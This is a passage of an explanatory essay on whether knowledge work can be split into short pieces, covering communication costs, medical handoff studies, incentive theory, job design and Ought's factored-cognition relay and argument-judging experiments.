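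His example is a program that one good programmer could write in a week or two, and he reasons about the designs without measuring how long each took. Even in a program this small, his own design mistakenly specified the order of the rotated lines, which the other modules didn't need to know, and this ruled out some good ways to build the program. He noticed only with hindsight. To hide the decisions that are likely to change, designers have to know which ones they are, and on a new kind of problem they often learn this by solving it.

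Hardware teams have the same difficulty. One reader who replied to Wentworth's post had worked on many design teams, and granted that ten people can design something better and more complex than any of them could alone, but said that team members had to keep explaining things to one another until their understanding of the task largely overlapped. In a previous job, this reader wasn't the best at algorithms, lasers, programmable chips or customers' requirements, but worked on all four because problems in one area could often be solved in another. The solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once somebody realised that the customers needed something slightly different.

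Suppose a manager had given the laser group a fixed specification and told the algorithm group to assume the laser group would meet it. Each group could have worked hard on its own part without finding the easy solution. The reader predicted that the project would collapse if a hundred people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. This is one person's untested judgement, but it follows from the need for overlapping knowledge. A hundred people would need ten times as much explaining to reach the same understanding, and each would have a tenth of the time for it.

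### Counting the conversations

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, gave this problem its best-known arithmetic in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If each of *n* people may have to coordinate with every other, there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible channels between them. Ten people have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. If every pair needs ten minutes a week, each member of the group of ten spends an hour and a half talking, while each member of the group of a hundred spends 16½ hours.

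According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because of the extra communication channels and partly because newcomers have to learn the project from people who are already busy. Suppose ten programmers have four weeks left, and their manager adds five more. Each newcomer spends three weeks learning the system, taking up half of an experienced colleague's time. The newcomers contribute five weeks of work in total, but the original team loses seven and a half. With eight weeks left, the newcomers would contribute 25 weeks for the same loss. The law therefore applies to projects that are nearly due, and managers can avoid the delay by hiring early enough.

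The formula for channels overstates the problem when most pairs have no reason to talk. If the hundred people are split into ten teams of ten, with one leader each, there are 450 channels within the teams and 45 between the leaders, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. A written specification can also replace many conversations. An assembly line of a hundred people needs only 99 links, and so does a tree of a hundred Hughs, because each Hugh except the first answers to only one person above.

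Removing channels saves effort only if people didn't need them. When someone in one team discovers something that matters to an ordinary member of another, the news has to pass through both leaders. If each of those three conversations gets the point across 90 percent of the time, the news arrives 73 percent of the time. A line has very few channels, so most pairs of workers can communicate only through others. In a line of twelve, news from the first worker takes eleven handoffs to reach the last, and at the same rate it arrives only 31 percent of the time.

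### Measured losses

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of what is lost in handoffs, because doctors pass on their patients at the end of every shift. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied the children's wards of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, trained junior doctors in a new handoff method called I-PASS for six months, and then counted errors again for six months at the same time of year.

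Each letter in I-PASS stands for a step in handing a patient from one doctor to the next. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, gives a summary, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. These steps cover several things a half-finished file tends to leave out, such as doubts and plans for surprises.

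Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Injuries caused by errors fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients had become easier to treat. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, while medication errors, the most common type, did not change significantly.

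The study had no control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the training had taken place, although the doctors who classified each incident did not. The programme also included workshops, feedback and a publicity campaign, so nobody can say how much the checklist contributed. But handoffs improved at the same time, and if that explains most of the reduction in errors, the old handoffs had been causing a good deal of harm. They also left out information that doctors could have passed on in almost the same time. A lot of what goes missing at a handoff is therefore ordinary information that people would mention if reminded, so Polanyi's tacit knowledge can't fully explain the loss.

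An analyst who takes over the drill study has a harder task in some ways than a doctor who takes over a patient. The doctor can learn much of the current state by examining the patient, as a worker can by looking at the car door. Doctors also make the same kind of handoff many times a week, so practice with one checklist soon helps them.

Software development is less uniform work. In a 2003 study of the telecommunications company Lucent, James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus found that changes to software took about two and a half times as long when the people involved worked at different sites as when similar changes were made at one site. People at separate sites can still exchange code and documents, so the delay suggests that these are a poor substitute for working together. But the figure measures elapsed time, not labour, and some of the delay was probably waiting. The study also compared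 locations, so it does not show what happens when a firm splits the same job into smaller steps.

### What a good interface costs

People who favour decomposition can reply that all this is an argument for better interfaces, the rules and formats by which separate parts fit together. Modern technology depends on interfaces, which let anyone plug in a drill without knowing how the power station works. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's main example in *Design Rules* (2000) is IBM's System/360 computers. IBM decided in advance how the parts would connect, so separate groups, and later rival companies, could develop processors, disk drives and other equipment independently.

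Somebody has to do that work first, and it can't be split up in the same way. In the conventional version of Parnas's index program, the groups would have to design the shared tables together before any of them could start, and he expected this to be a major part of the job. His own version needs simpler agreements and lets people start sooner, but it would run much more slowly if programmers built it in the usual way, because the modules call one another so often.

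Interfaces also rule out solutions that cross them, such as fixing the laser with a new algorithm. A participant in the online debate *How to partition teams to move fast?* accepts that a large group needs narrow interfaces to work in parallel, but calls the loss of efficiency a "devilish price". Another replies that anyone directing more than ten people has to divide the problem, noting that SpaceX in its early years divided responsibility into structures, avionics, propulsion and launch. Both may be right, since a rocket company that needs hundreds of engineers may accept a good deal of waste to finish years sooner, while a toolmaker with one market analysis has no such reason to accept it.

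Even a good interface between workers needs upkeep. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* says its most evident limitation is getting staff to keep following the method. It cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) is more encouraging, reporting that eight of the nine things it looked for in handoffs were still better after 18 months. But it found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions, so better handoffs don't guarantee a measurable benefit to patients.

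Firms can avoid some of these problems by keeping the previous worker available for questions. Group B got its compiler because it could ask group A, and a doctor can phone a colleague who has gone home. Ten-minute workers who have moved on to other cases are less help because they soon forget the details. Some versions of HCH let a person ask the same copy further questions. Each copy then has to remember its part for as long as anyone might ask about it, and the more questions it answers, the more it learns about the rest of the problem.

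## How do checking, pay and responsibility affect how work is divided?

Handoffs would lose information even if everyone worked carefully. But employees also get bored, cut corners and quit, so a firm that divides a job has to check whether each person did their part properly. This is easy on a car line, because a gauge shows within seconds whether a machined part is the right size, and the inspector needn't know what the part is for. To check an analyst's choice of competitors, somebody has to look at the drill market again, which can take as long as the original choice did.

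### The price of a check

Suppose an analysis has twelve steps that take one analyst ten minutes each, and a manager then spends 15 minutes reviewing the result, for a total of 135 minutes. Twelve specialists who need eight minutes per step would finish the steps in 96 minutes. But each specialist builds on a file they can't judge themselves, so somebody checks every step before passing it on.

| Time to check each step | Total time on the line |
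|---|---|
| 5 seconds, with a gauge | 97 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 156 minutes |
| 8 minutes, by redoing the step | 192 minutes |

The assembly line takes less labour than a lone analyst only if a check takes less than 3¼ minutes. Specialising saved a fifth of the labour, but a five-minute check adds back more than that.

The firm could check less often. If one step in a hundred goes wrong and each mistake wastes two hours, a perfect check saves an average of 1.2 minutes per step. That easily justifies using the gauge, but not a five-minute review. If a mistake wastes 20 hours, the check saves 12 minutes, so the firm should do the review and give up the time it gained by specialising. Checking a random tenth of the steps takes much less time and may keep people careful, but it misses nine mistakes in ten.

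The firm could also review only the finished analysis, which would cut the line's time to 111 minutes. This works if the final report reveals mistakes, but it may not reveal that someone left out the discount chains. A lone analyst who left them out has eleven more steps in which to notice, while a worker on the line has already moved on to another case.

Babbage thought buyers should count the cost of verifying a product as part of its price. He reported that the British government had found it cheaper to build its own flour mills than to check every sack it bought. The office equivalent is for the person who needs a price table to make it themselves instead of checking someone else's.

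### Who gets the credit

Checking each step also shows a firm whom to reward. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained what happens when a firm can't tell how much each worker contributed. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Anyone can count the boxes they load in a day, but nobody can tell from the count how hard each man lifted. Alchian and Demsetz call this team production. If the men split the proceeds equally, each receives half the value of his own extra effort, so both have a reason to slack. In a team of twelve, someone who puts in an extra hour worth $60 receives $5 for it.

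Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches the other workers, can replace them, and keeps whatever is left after paying their wages, so the monitor profits from watching well. But a monitor can learn much more by watching people lift than by watching them think. Alchian and Demsetz noted that it's harder to direct a lawyer preparing a case than a crew loading trucks, and suggested that this is why professionals often form partnerships and share the profits.

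Machinists on a line mostly avoid the problem because an inspector can measure each part as it leaves a station. But if analysts worked on a line and the drills didn't sell in Poland, the toolmaker couldn't easily tell whether the price table or the demand estimate was at fault. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* distinguishes contributions that are expensive to measure from those that are impossible to separate because the inputs reinforce one another. Suppose the finished analysis is worth $10,000 and would be worthless without either the price table or the demand estimate. Losing either one would cost the firm $10,000, so the two contributions add up to twice what the firm received, and more careful measurement wouldn't settle how to share the credit.

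When one worker handles a whole case, the firm doesn't have to divide credit or blame for the result among several people. It still has to tell skill from luck. It can do this for an insurance clerk, who settles hundreds of claims a year, some of which customers dispute. It has much less evidence about an analyst who studies one market a year.

### Paying for the part that shows

Even one person's work has parts that are easy to measure and parts that aren't. Suppose the toolmaker pays its price collector $1 for each price. Copying a price takes a minute, and checking that it's current takes two more. A collector who checks every price earns $20 an hour and one who only copies them earns $60, but their tables look the same.

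Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do about this. Their workers divide a limited amount of attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy measures of the results. Stronger rewards produce more effort but also make pay depend more on luck, for which the worker wants compensation. In the simplest case, with one task, the employer should pay the worker this share of the value of any extra output:

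1 / (1 + *r* · *c* · σ²),

where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *c* is how steeply the burden of extra effort rises, and σ² is the noise in the measure. If *r* · *c* is 1, the best share is 80 percent when the noise is 0.25 and 20 percent when it is 4.

When a worker has several tasks, a bonus for one of them draws attention away from other tasks that compete for the same attention. If one of those other tasks matters and can't be measured, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even when the first task can be measured well. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests didn't measure. Scores can also mislead because teachers can cheat. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve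 her own rating.

An employer can avoid the problem by changing the jobs. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught higher-level thinking, the school could pay the first by results and the second a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can benefit from dividing tasks this way even between two identical workers, giving one the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks. This reason for narrow jobs doesn't depend on practice or wages. Cabot Bank's keyers fit this explanation well, since a computer can count the amounts they type and compare them with the totals on the deposit slips.

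There is some field evidence that tasks compete for effort. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports an experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and then collect payment. Those who scanned faster took longer to collect payment. When the store had a machine collect payment instead, cashiers put more effort into scanning. Because a machine did the other task, the narrower job didn't require coordination with another cashier.

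The price collector's job is harder to split. Speed and care are part of the same act, and if a second person confirms each price, the firm is again paying for a check at every step. It will probably do better to pay a salary. It then gains less from dividing the work into steps it can count, and it can let the analyst do the whole case.

Employers often restrict what else salaried workers may do. In the model, these rules are tightest where performance is hardest to measure, because the employer can't use a bonus to keep the worker's attention on the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents when some part of a salesperson's performance was hard to measure. This fits the theory, but it concerns whether the company employs the salesperson, not how finely the work is divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom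 admit that their model oversimplifies job design by letting the employer group tasks in any way. It also leaves out the benefit of giving one person two tasks when doing each helps with the other, which was the main reason for merging jobs upstairs at Cabot Bank.

### One person to answer for it

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that each task should be one person's responsibility. Suppose tying part of a worker's pay to a noisy measure costs the employer $500 a year in extra wages to make up for the risk. Tying two people's pay to the same measure costs $1,000. The employer can get the same effort for less by giving each of them sole responsibility for different tasks. An assembly line with one person per station satisfies this rule, so the result doesn't favour whole-case work.

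A client whose building leaks or whose lawsuit fails usually wants one person who can explain what happened, and courts and professional bodies often require one. In US federal courts, at least one lawyer must sign each filing. The signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing's factual claims have support. The ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers bars engineers from signing plans that they neither prepared nor directed, but it lets one engineer take responsibility for a whole project if the engineers who prepared each technical segment sign their own part.

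These rules allow firms to divide work, but they require someone to check it. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One lawyer had done the research, and the other, who was admitted to practise in that court, signed the brief without reading the decisions. To sign responsibly, he would have had to look up each case. A lawyer who signs a brief assembled from a dozen people's work has to check every part this way, which may take longer than writing much of it alone.

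When work is easy enough to check, a firm can divide it roughly like an assembly line and still have someone responsible for the result. In large lawsuits, law firms hire temporary lawyers to sort thousands of documents by whether they are relevant to the case or confidential. Senior lawyers write the instructions, review samples and answer to the court for the result. Each document needs only a few standard labels, and a reviewer can check them by reading the document. The argument of the case depends on what turns up in the documents, and firms don't divide the work of developing it among temporary staff.

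### Boredom and variety

People may also work worse in narrow jobs because they get bored. Smith praised the pin factory, but he expected a lifetime of a few simple operations to leave workers ignorant and unable to solve problems. If boredom offsets the benefit of practice, an assembly line could be slower than expected.

The best data come from Shinsei Bank in Japan, which processed home-loan applications on what was very nearly an assembly line. *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012) covers 598,393 tasks that 111 workers did there between June 2007 and December 2009. Workers carried out seventeen stages, such as typing in one part of an application or requesting a credit report, and a task took 2.74 minutes on average. Software chose each worker's next task, and nobody had special training for any stage. Even credit approval went to an ordinary line worker,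 whose screen showed in green, yellow or red how the applicant compared with the bank's standards. Marginal cases went to a manager. The bank could put this decision on a line because somebody had already worked out the standards.

Specialising helped within a single day. By the hundredth task, someone who had done only one kind of task would be 3.7 percent faster than average, compared with 2.3 percent for someone who had divided the day equally among four kinds. Workers slowed down just after a switch, though they got better at switching with practice. Over longer periods, variety helped more. Staats and Gino calculate that over 10,000 tasks, or about 100 working days, a worker who did four kinds of task each day could be 23 percent faster than one who did only one kind. They think variety kept people interested and let them use what they had learned at one stage in another. They recommend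 giving a worker one kind of task for the day and a different kind on other days.

The 23 percent is a projection from a statistical model, not a comparison of workers who followed the two schedules. The bank didn't assign tasks at random, although the software didn't take workers' talents into account. Staats and Gino also found no sign that some workers consistently got more variety than others. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Staats has told Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's collaborators about the data in their joint papers, that Gino didn't collect the data for this one. The project doesn't vet such answers.

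The study also shows how much effort can vary when the job stays the same. The bank paid by the hour, with no bonus or daily quota. On Saturdays, it sent people home once they finished the day's work, and they worked faster than on any other day, apparently without making more mistakes. Staats and Gino conclude that there was slack on weekdays.

However, this is weak evidence for whole-case work. Shinsei's workers moved between stages of different applications, and none followed one loan from start to finish. A firm can provide that variety on an assembly line by rotating people between stations. Staats and Gino also say that their results concern procedural tasks, which they distinguish from the knowledge work of scientists or surgeons.

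Programming is closer to such work, and the benefits of variety seem more limited there. *A Matter of Balance* analyses 5,711 maintenance tasks by 88 people at an offshore software support operation. Specialising raised productivity, and too much variety hindered learning. But a programmer who specialises in similar bugs still handles each one from start to finish, as the inheritance lawyer does with estates.

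### Enriched jobs and turnover

Since the 1960s, firms have also tried job enrichment, which means giving workers more responsibility for planning and checking their own work. In *One More Time: How Do You Motivate Employees?* (1968), the psychologist Frederick Herzberg described a trial at a large company where correspondents answered letters from shareholders. Supervisors normally checked and signed every reply. In the trial groups, correspondents signed their own letters and were personally responsible for their quality, and supervisors checked only a tenth of experienced correspondents' letters. The trial groups did worse at first, but after six months they were ahead of the control groups on a combined measure of quality and speed, and they liked their jobs more.

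This is better evidence than most stories about reorganised offices because it includes control groups, although Herzberg was a leading advocate of the method. Some of the gain in speed probably had little to do with motivation, because letters no longer had to wait on a supervisor's desk. The company had been paying to have every letter checked, and apparently many of those checks weren't needed.

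Enrichment also seems to make people less likely to quit. In *Strategies for Reducing Employee Turnover* (1985), Glenn McEvoy and Wayne Cascio combined 20 experiments involving 6,492 people and found that enriching jobs reduced turnover about twice as much as giving applicants a realistic picture of the work.

Firms with narrow jobs can tolerate more turnover, though. Cabot Bank lost 30 percent of its exceptions clerks a year under the old system. If a narrow job takes eight hours to learn, turnover at that rate requires 2.4 hours of training per position per year. A broad job that takes 80 hours to learn requires 12 hours a year even if turnover falls by half. If formal training were the only consideration, the firm should keep the narrow jobs. Broader jobs are worth the extra training when people who stay become much better at the work or know things about particular customers that a replacement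 wouldn't. Those conditions are more common in analysis and design than in typing up loan forms.

### Did employers divide work to control it?

Some economists and historians disagree with the explanation given so far, that employers divide work when it saves them money on a given amount of output. Marglin argued in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974), and again in *Knowledge and Power* (1984), that capitalists adopted the detailed division of labour more for the control it gave them than for its efficiency.

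Marglin's main example is the putting-out system that preceded factories in much of Europe. A merchant supplied cottagers with materials, each household did one stage of the work, and the merchant collected the result. Someone who knew how to do only one stage couldn't make and sell the finished product. Marglin argues that the merchant made himself necessary by keeping to himself how the stages fitted together and where to sell the product.

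Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) extended the argument to the twentieth century. Braverman argued that an employer buys people's capacity to work for a number of hours, with no guarantee of how much they will do, so managers try to take decisions about the work away from the people who do it. Dividing a skilled job into simple ones makes labour cheaper, as Babbage had explained, and makes each worker easier to replace. Critics object that Braverman overlooked jobs that became more skilled and gave too little attention to workers' resistance.

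The economist Paul Samuelson had already raised the obvious objection to accounts like Marglin's. If the boss adds nothing, workers could set up for themselves, or hire the capital they need, and undercut him. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, answers in part that many outworkers owed money to the merchant who gave them materials, so they couldn't easily take their work elsewhere. But Berg also accepts the historian David Landes's reply to Marglin that dividing work did lower costs. In eighteenth-century Birmingham, a man stamping metal buttons could produce at least twice as many if a child placed and removed them. The man earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child one or two. The economist Oliver Williamson proposed a third explanation, that factories saved on transport, stocks and quality control even without better machines.

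If Marglin is right about employers' motives, the absence of assembly lines in knowledge work is more puzzling, because employers would have wanted to divide analysis and design to control the people doing that work, even at some loss of output. Perhaps they couldn't, because professionals had scarce skills, licences and associations that let them refuse narrower jobs. In that case, firms' avoidance of assembly lines would show little about whether thinking can be divided well.

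The two explanations make different predictions for cases where workers' bargaining power changes but the work doesn't. If bargaining power keeps professional jobs whole, firms should start splitting them soon after a licence requirement ends or a surplus of graduates appears. Berg's history suggests this needn't happen, because bargaining power changed the terms on which people worked more than how the work was divided in two early textile industries. Lancashire cotton and East Midlands hosiery both used the putting-out system. Labour was scarcer in Lancashire, and workers there had more control over their dealings with merchants, while the crowded labour market of the East Midlands left knitters badly exploited.

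Hours and wages also help show whether dividing work saves labour or mainly strengthens the employer's bargaining power. If merging jobs reduces the hours needed per case, the divided jobs were wasteful, whatever the employer's motive. If splitting jobs leaves the hours unchanged but lowers the pay of people with the same skills, the employer has gained mainly in bargaining power. Merging jobs upstairs at Cabot Bank saved labour, and managers did it even though the new skills made their clerks attractive to other banks. An employer concerned above all with control would have kept the narrow jobs. This one department can't show whether the same holds for professionals, who have much more power than clerks.

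Partners in a law firm own the business and profit from junior lawyers' work, so they have good reason to divide that work if doing so is cheaper. They already divide document review among temporary lawyers. They could also hire temporary lawyers to write ten-minute pieces of the main argument, under the same professional rules and from the same labour market, but they rarely do. The cost of briefing these lawyers and checking what they write explains this better than their bargaining power does.

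## Can people solve hard problems in short pieces without seeing the whole?

Programmers have tried solving puzzles in ten-minute pieces, though law firms don't seem to have tried writing a brief that way. Several of the reasons firms keep jobs whole don't apply in experiments like this, because volunteers don't bargain over wages, need no licence and have little reason to shirk. If they still struggle, the cause is probably the work itself or the way the experimenters split it.

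### The relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a programming relay for Ought, the nonprofit behind factored cognition. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had not seen this work before, took over. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

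In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, each of which would have taken one of them about 20 to 90 minutes alone. After 48 hours of work, they had solved four. (Ought's report at the time gives 98 people and 47 hours.)

Some of the other 36 problems hardly got enough time for a fair test. Ought counted 281 turns, an average of seven per problem, or 70 minutes. Fifteen problems had fewer than five turns, so each got at most 40 minutes of work in total. A lone programmer might well have failed at many of them in that time.

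The longest chain also failed, although its 41 players spent almost seven hours on the problem. It was about "pandigital step numbers", which contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players made a lot of progress, but one line of their program wrongly recorded each number's first digit as missing. This mistake would make the program reject 9876543210, the smallest number that qualifies, because its only 9 is at the front. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and the organisers think it probably contributed to the failure. Finding it in ten minutes was difficult because a player first had to understand both the problem and the code.

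The bug might have been easier to find with a test. Exactly one ten-digit number qualifies, so a player who ran the program on ten-digit numbers alone and got zero would have known that something was wrong. Ought lists writing such tests for parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed to help. So the bug doesn't show that the problem couldn't be split, but nobody in the chain had both the time and the understanding to protect the others from it.

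Notes caused trouble too. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, this player spent the full ten minutes reading the problem and the notes.

A relay can stall this way, however many people join it. Suppose that each turn adds notes that take half a minute to read. The first player then has ten minutes for new work, the second has nine and a half, and the twenty-first has none. The whole relay can do at most 105 minutes of new work. With 30-minute turns the limit is about 15 hours, so turns three times as long allow almost nine times as much work. Players can raise the limit by condensing the notes, and on several problems they spent turns tidying up and writing out next steps. This takes time, but it can let a relay finish slowly when it would otherwise never finish.

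The relay worked best when someone had separated out a piece that the next player could do without understanding the rest. On one problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had worked out that the program needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A later player could write that test in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. On another problem, Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer. A third chain's answer was off by only 0.00000001, which counted as a failure.

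### What the relay can and can't show

The organisers concluded that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person at this kind of problem. They wrote "probably" because they hadn't made a rigorous comparison, in which similar programmers would solve the same problems alone under the same conditions. Dividing 48 hours by four solutions gives 12 hours per solution, many times what one person would need, but most of the 48 hours went into problems that the players might have finished later.

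Wentworth's version, in his 2022 post against HCH and similar proposals, is much harsher. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that progress mostly didn't accumulate. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one most times, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth concluded that people had utterly failed to split the problems well, as he would have expected from watching companies. He also said the post was deliberately one-sided and less charitable than his considered view.

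His version agrees with the organisers' about the messy notes and the low success rate, but it doesn't fit Prize Strings, where the players did build on earlier work. The lone solver is also ambiguous evidence. A problem that somebody can solve in one turn was small enough for one turn, and the others may have failed because they were worse at such puzzles. Ought noted that skill varied widely and that some participants couldn't have solved these problems even working alone.

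Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made a forecast for a problem about rearranging digits. The number 41063625 is a cube, and its digits can form two other cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five. Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would slow the work more than fiftyfold, so if one person needed five hours, the relay would need over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. Under his rough model, the players would never finish unless one of them could solve the problem directly in ten minutes, but he said the model was wrong because it left out the clever strategies that players might develop over time. He thought a 45-minute problem much more feasible, though he could imagine the fifth player ignoring the first four and working out the answer.

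Shah's exception matters a lot here, because the solution is short once somebody sees it. If a program sorts the digits of every cube, 41063625 and its rearrangements all become 01234566, and the program only has to look for five cubes that match. If a player happened to think of this and succeeded, that wouldn't be evidence that people can split the problem. The poor results fit Shah's general expectation, but the relay didn't measure the size of any slowdown, so it can't confirm his figure of fifty.

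The design also limits what the results show about factored cognition. Most players attempted only a few problems, and Ought found that people needed several attempts before they focused on helping the next player instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. The players were mostly strangers, so they had little reason to trust the code they inherited. More importantly, each player had limited time but could see the whole problem and all earlier work, and the relay ran as a single chain. In a tree, somebody could have asked for the fast prime test while others worked on the rest, and the person writing it would have received one question instead of ten pages.

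In the same months, Ought tried trees of questions in seven one-hour sessions. Seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each person saw one small part of the tree, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass down further questions. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long, and the groups solved only a few before the hour ran out. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and that the frantic pace had made the task harder than necessary. It came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write.

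These trees at least divided the problem in the way that factored cognition requires. They took a lot of work, even though the participants were willing and met repeatedly to discuss strategy, and any of them could have answered the questions alone in minutes.

### Judging an answer piece by piece

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and instead had them judge other people's answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Ought had also found that answering any interesting question in pieces required extremely large trees.

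In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the writer of a music review thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, much less than the review. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to trick the judge, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question produced another pair of answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way.

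After several months, Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. The trees still grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision. If each question splits into six, a tree with three levels can contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 questions. To limit this growth, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers elsewhere. Ought had also hoped that players would discover good ways to split questions as they tried to win, but they found tricks that suited music reviews instead. It decided that a few people would have to work on strategies full time.

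Ought then ran a simpler experiment and published the numbers in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). It used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then built the best argument for the claim, using subclaims and a few short quotations supporting each one. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Participants saw just one step and estimated how likely the claim or subclaim was to be true on that evidence. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step in its argument did.

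Ought also tested the claims with no argument, and with a one-step argument that went directly from quotations to claim.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| One-step argument | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Argument with subclaims, judged step by step | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments helped a little, but rejecting every claim would have been right 51 percent of the time. Splitting the arguments into more steps didn't clearly help, because the results in the last two rows are too close for Ought to tell apart and some of the judges in the last row saw more text. Ought also chose the passing marks separately for each row after seeing the data. With another choice, the step-by-step method was right only 59 percent of the time. Small changes in the rule made a large difference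 because the participants disagreed so widely about the same steps.

True claims may be rejected even more often when the arguments for them are longer. The arguments here had 4.2 steps on average, and 42 percent of the true claims passed, about what would happen if each sound step had an independent 81 percent chance of passing. At that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass only about 2 percent of the time. Ought hoped that larger trees would work better because each step could be simpler. But the steps would have to be much simpler, or people would have to judge them much more reliably, to make up for the greater number of steps.

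Nine false claims passed under the rule that Ought used to study mistakes. One was that a film featured "a group of high-school activists". The quotations supporting it called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Someone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, partly because one had graduated from college. But the evidence was spread across the review, and the second expert couldn't find a passage of 200 characters that corrected the impression.

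Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics caused the excitement. The reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotations, so had no way to say that evidence was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine cases. A price table that leaves out the discount chains is similarly hard to fault, because every price in it may be correct.

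True claims could fail for a related reason. One review conveyed that the film was good through a whole paragraph about the small humiliations of a woman's daily life, but no single sentence in it was enough to show this. Ought thought larger trees would help with this problem, and that letting the second expert explain an objection in words would help with the missing evidence. Both changes give people more context but require more work.

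The method already took a lot of work, with about 32 judgments per review for the arguments with subclaims. If each took a minute, the participants spent half an hour on a question that one person could settle by reading a page. That can be worthwhile for the texts Ought cared about, which are too long or technical for any judge to read, but these reviews were neither. The experts were also Ought employees, and they chose claims that suited short arguments, so it's unclear whether the method would work even this well on other claims.

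### Paid crowds

Researchers who study paid online work have tried many more ways of splitting tasks, and some worked well. In 2010, Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented Soylent, a word processor add-in that sent text to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small jobs. They found that about 30 percent of the answers to open-ended requests were poor, so they had one group of workers mark passages that needed attention, a second rewrite them, and a third vote on the rewrites. In tests, workers shortened documents to 78 to 90 percent of their original length, and the proofreading version caught about two-thirds of the errors.

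CrowdForge, which Aniket Kittur and colleagues built in 2011, did the same for a larger product. One worker outlined an encyclopedia article about New York City, others collected facts for each section, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated the resulting articles higher than ones that single workers wrote for similar total pay, and about as high as the Simple English Wikipedia article. Splitting succeeded here, and the test included the kind of comparison that the relay lacked. But the single workers were a low standard, because a stranger who earns about three dollars for a whole article has little reason to work hard on it. Such an article also divides easily, since a paragraph on New York's history depends little on what another worker finds out about its restaurants.

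In both systems, the designers fixed the sequence of steps in advance. Turkomatic (2012) asked the workers to decide how to divide a task, as factored cognition also requires. According to the notes in 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, unsupervised workers had trouble planning, but planning succeeded on a range of tasks when the researchers recruited more knowledgeable people and the person who requested the work could edit the plan as it developed. So the workers could do the pieces, but someone who understood the purpose had to keep correcting how the task was divided.

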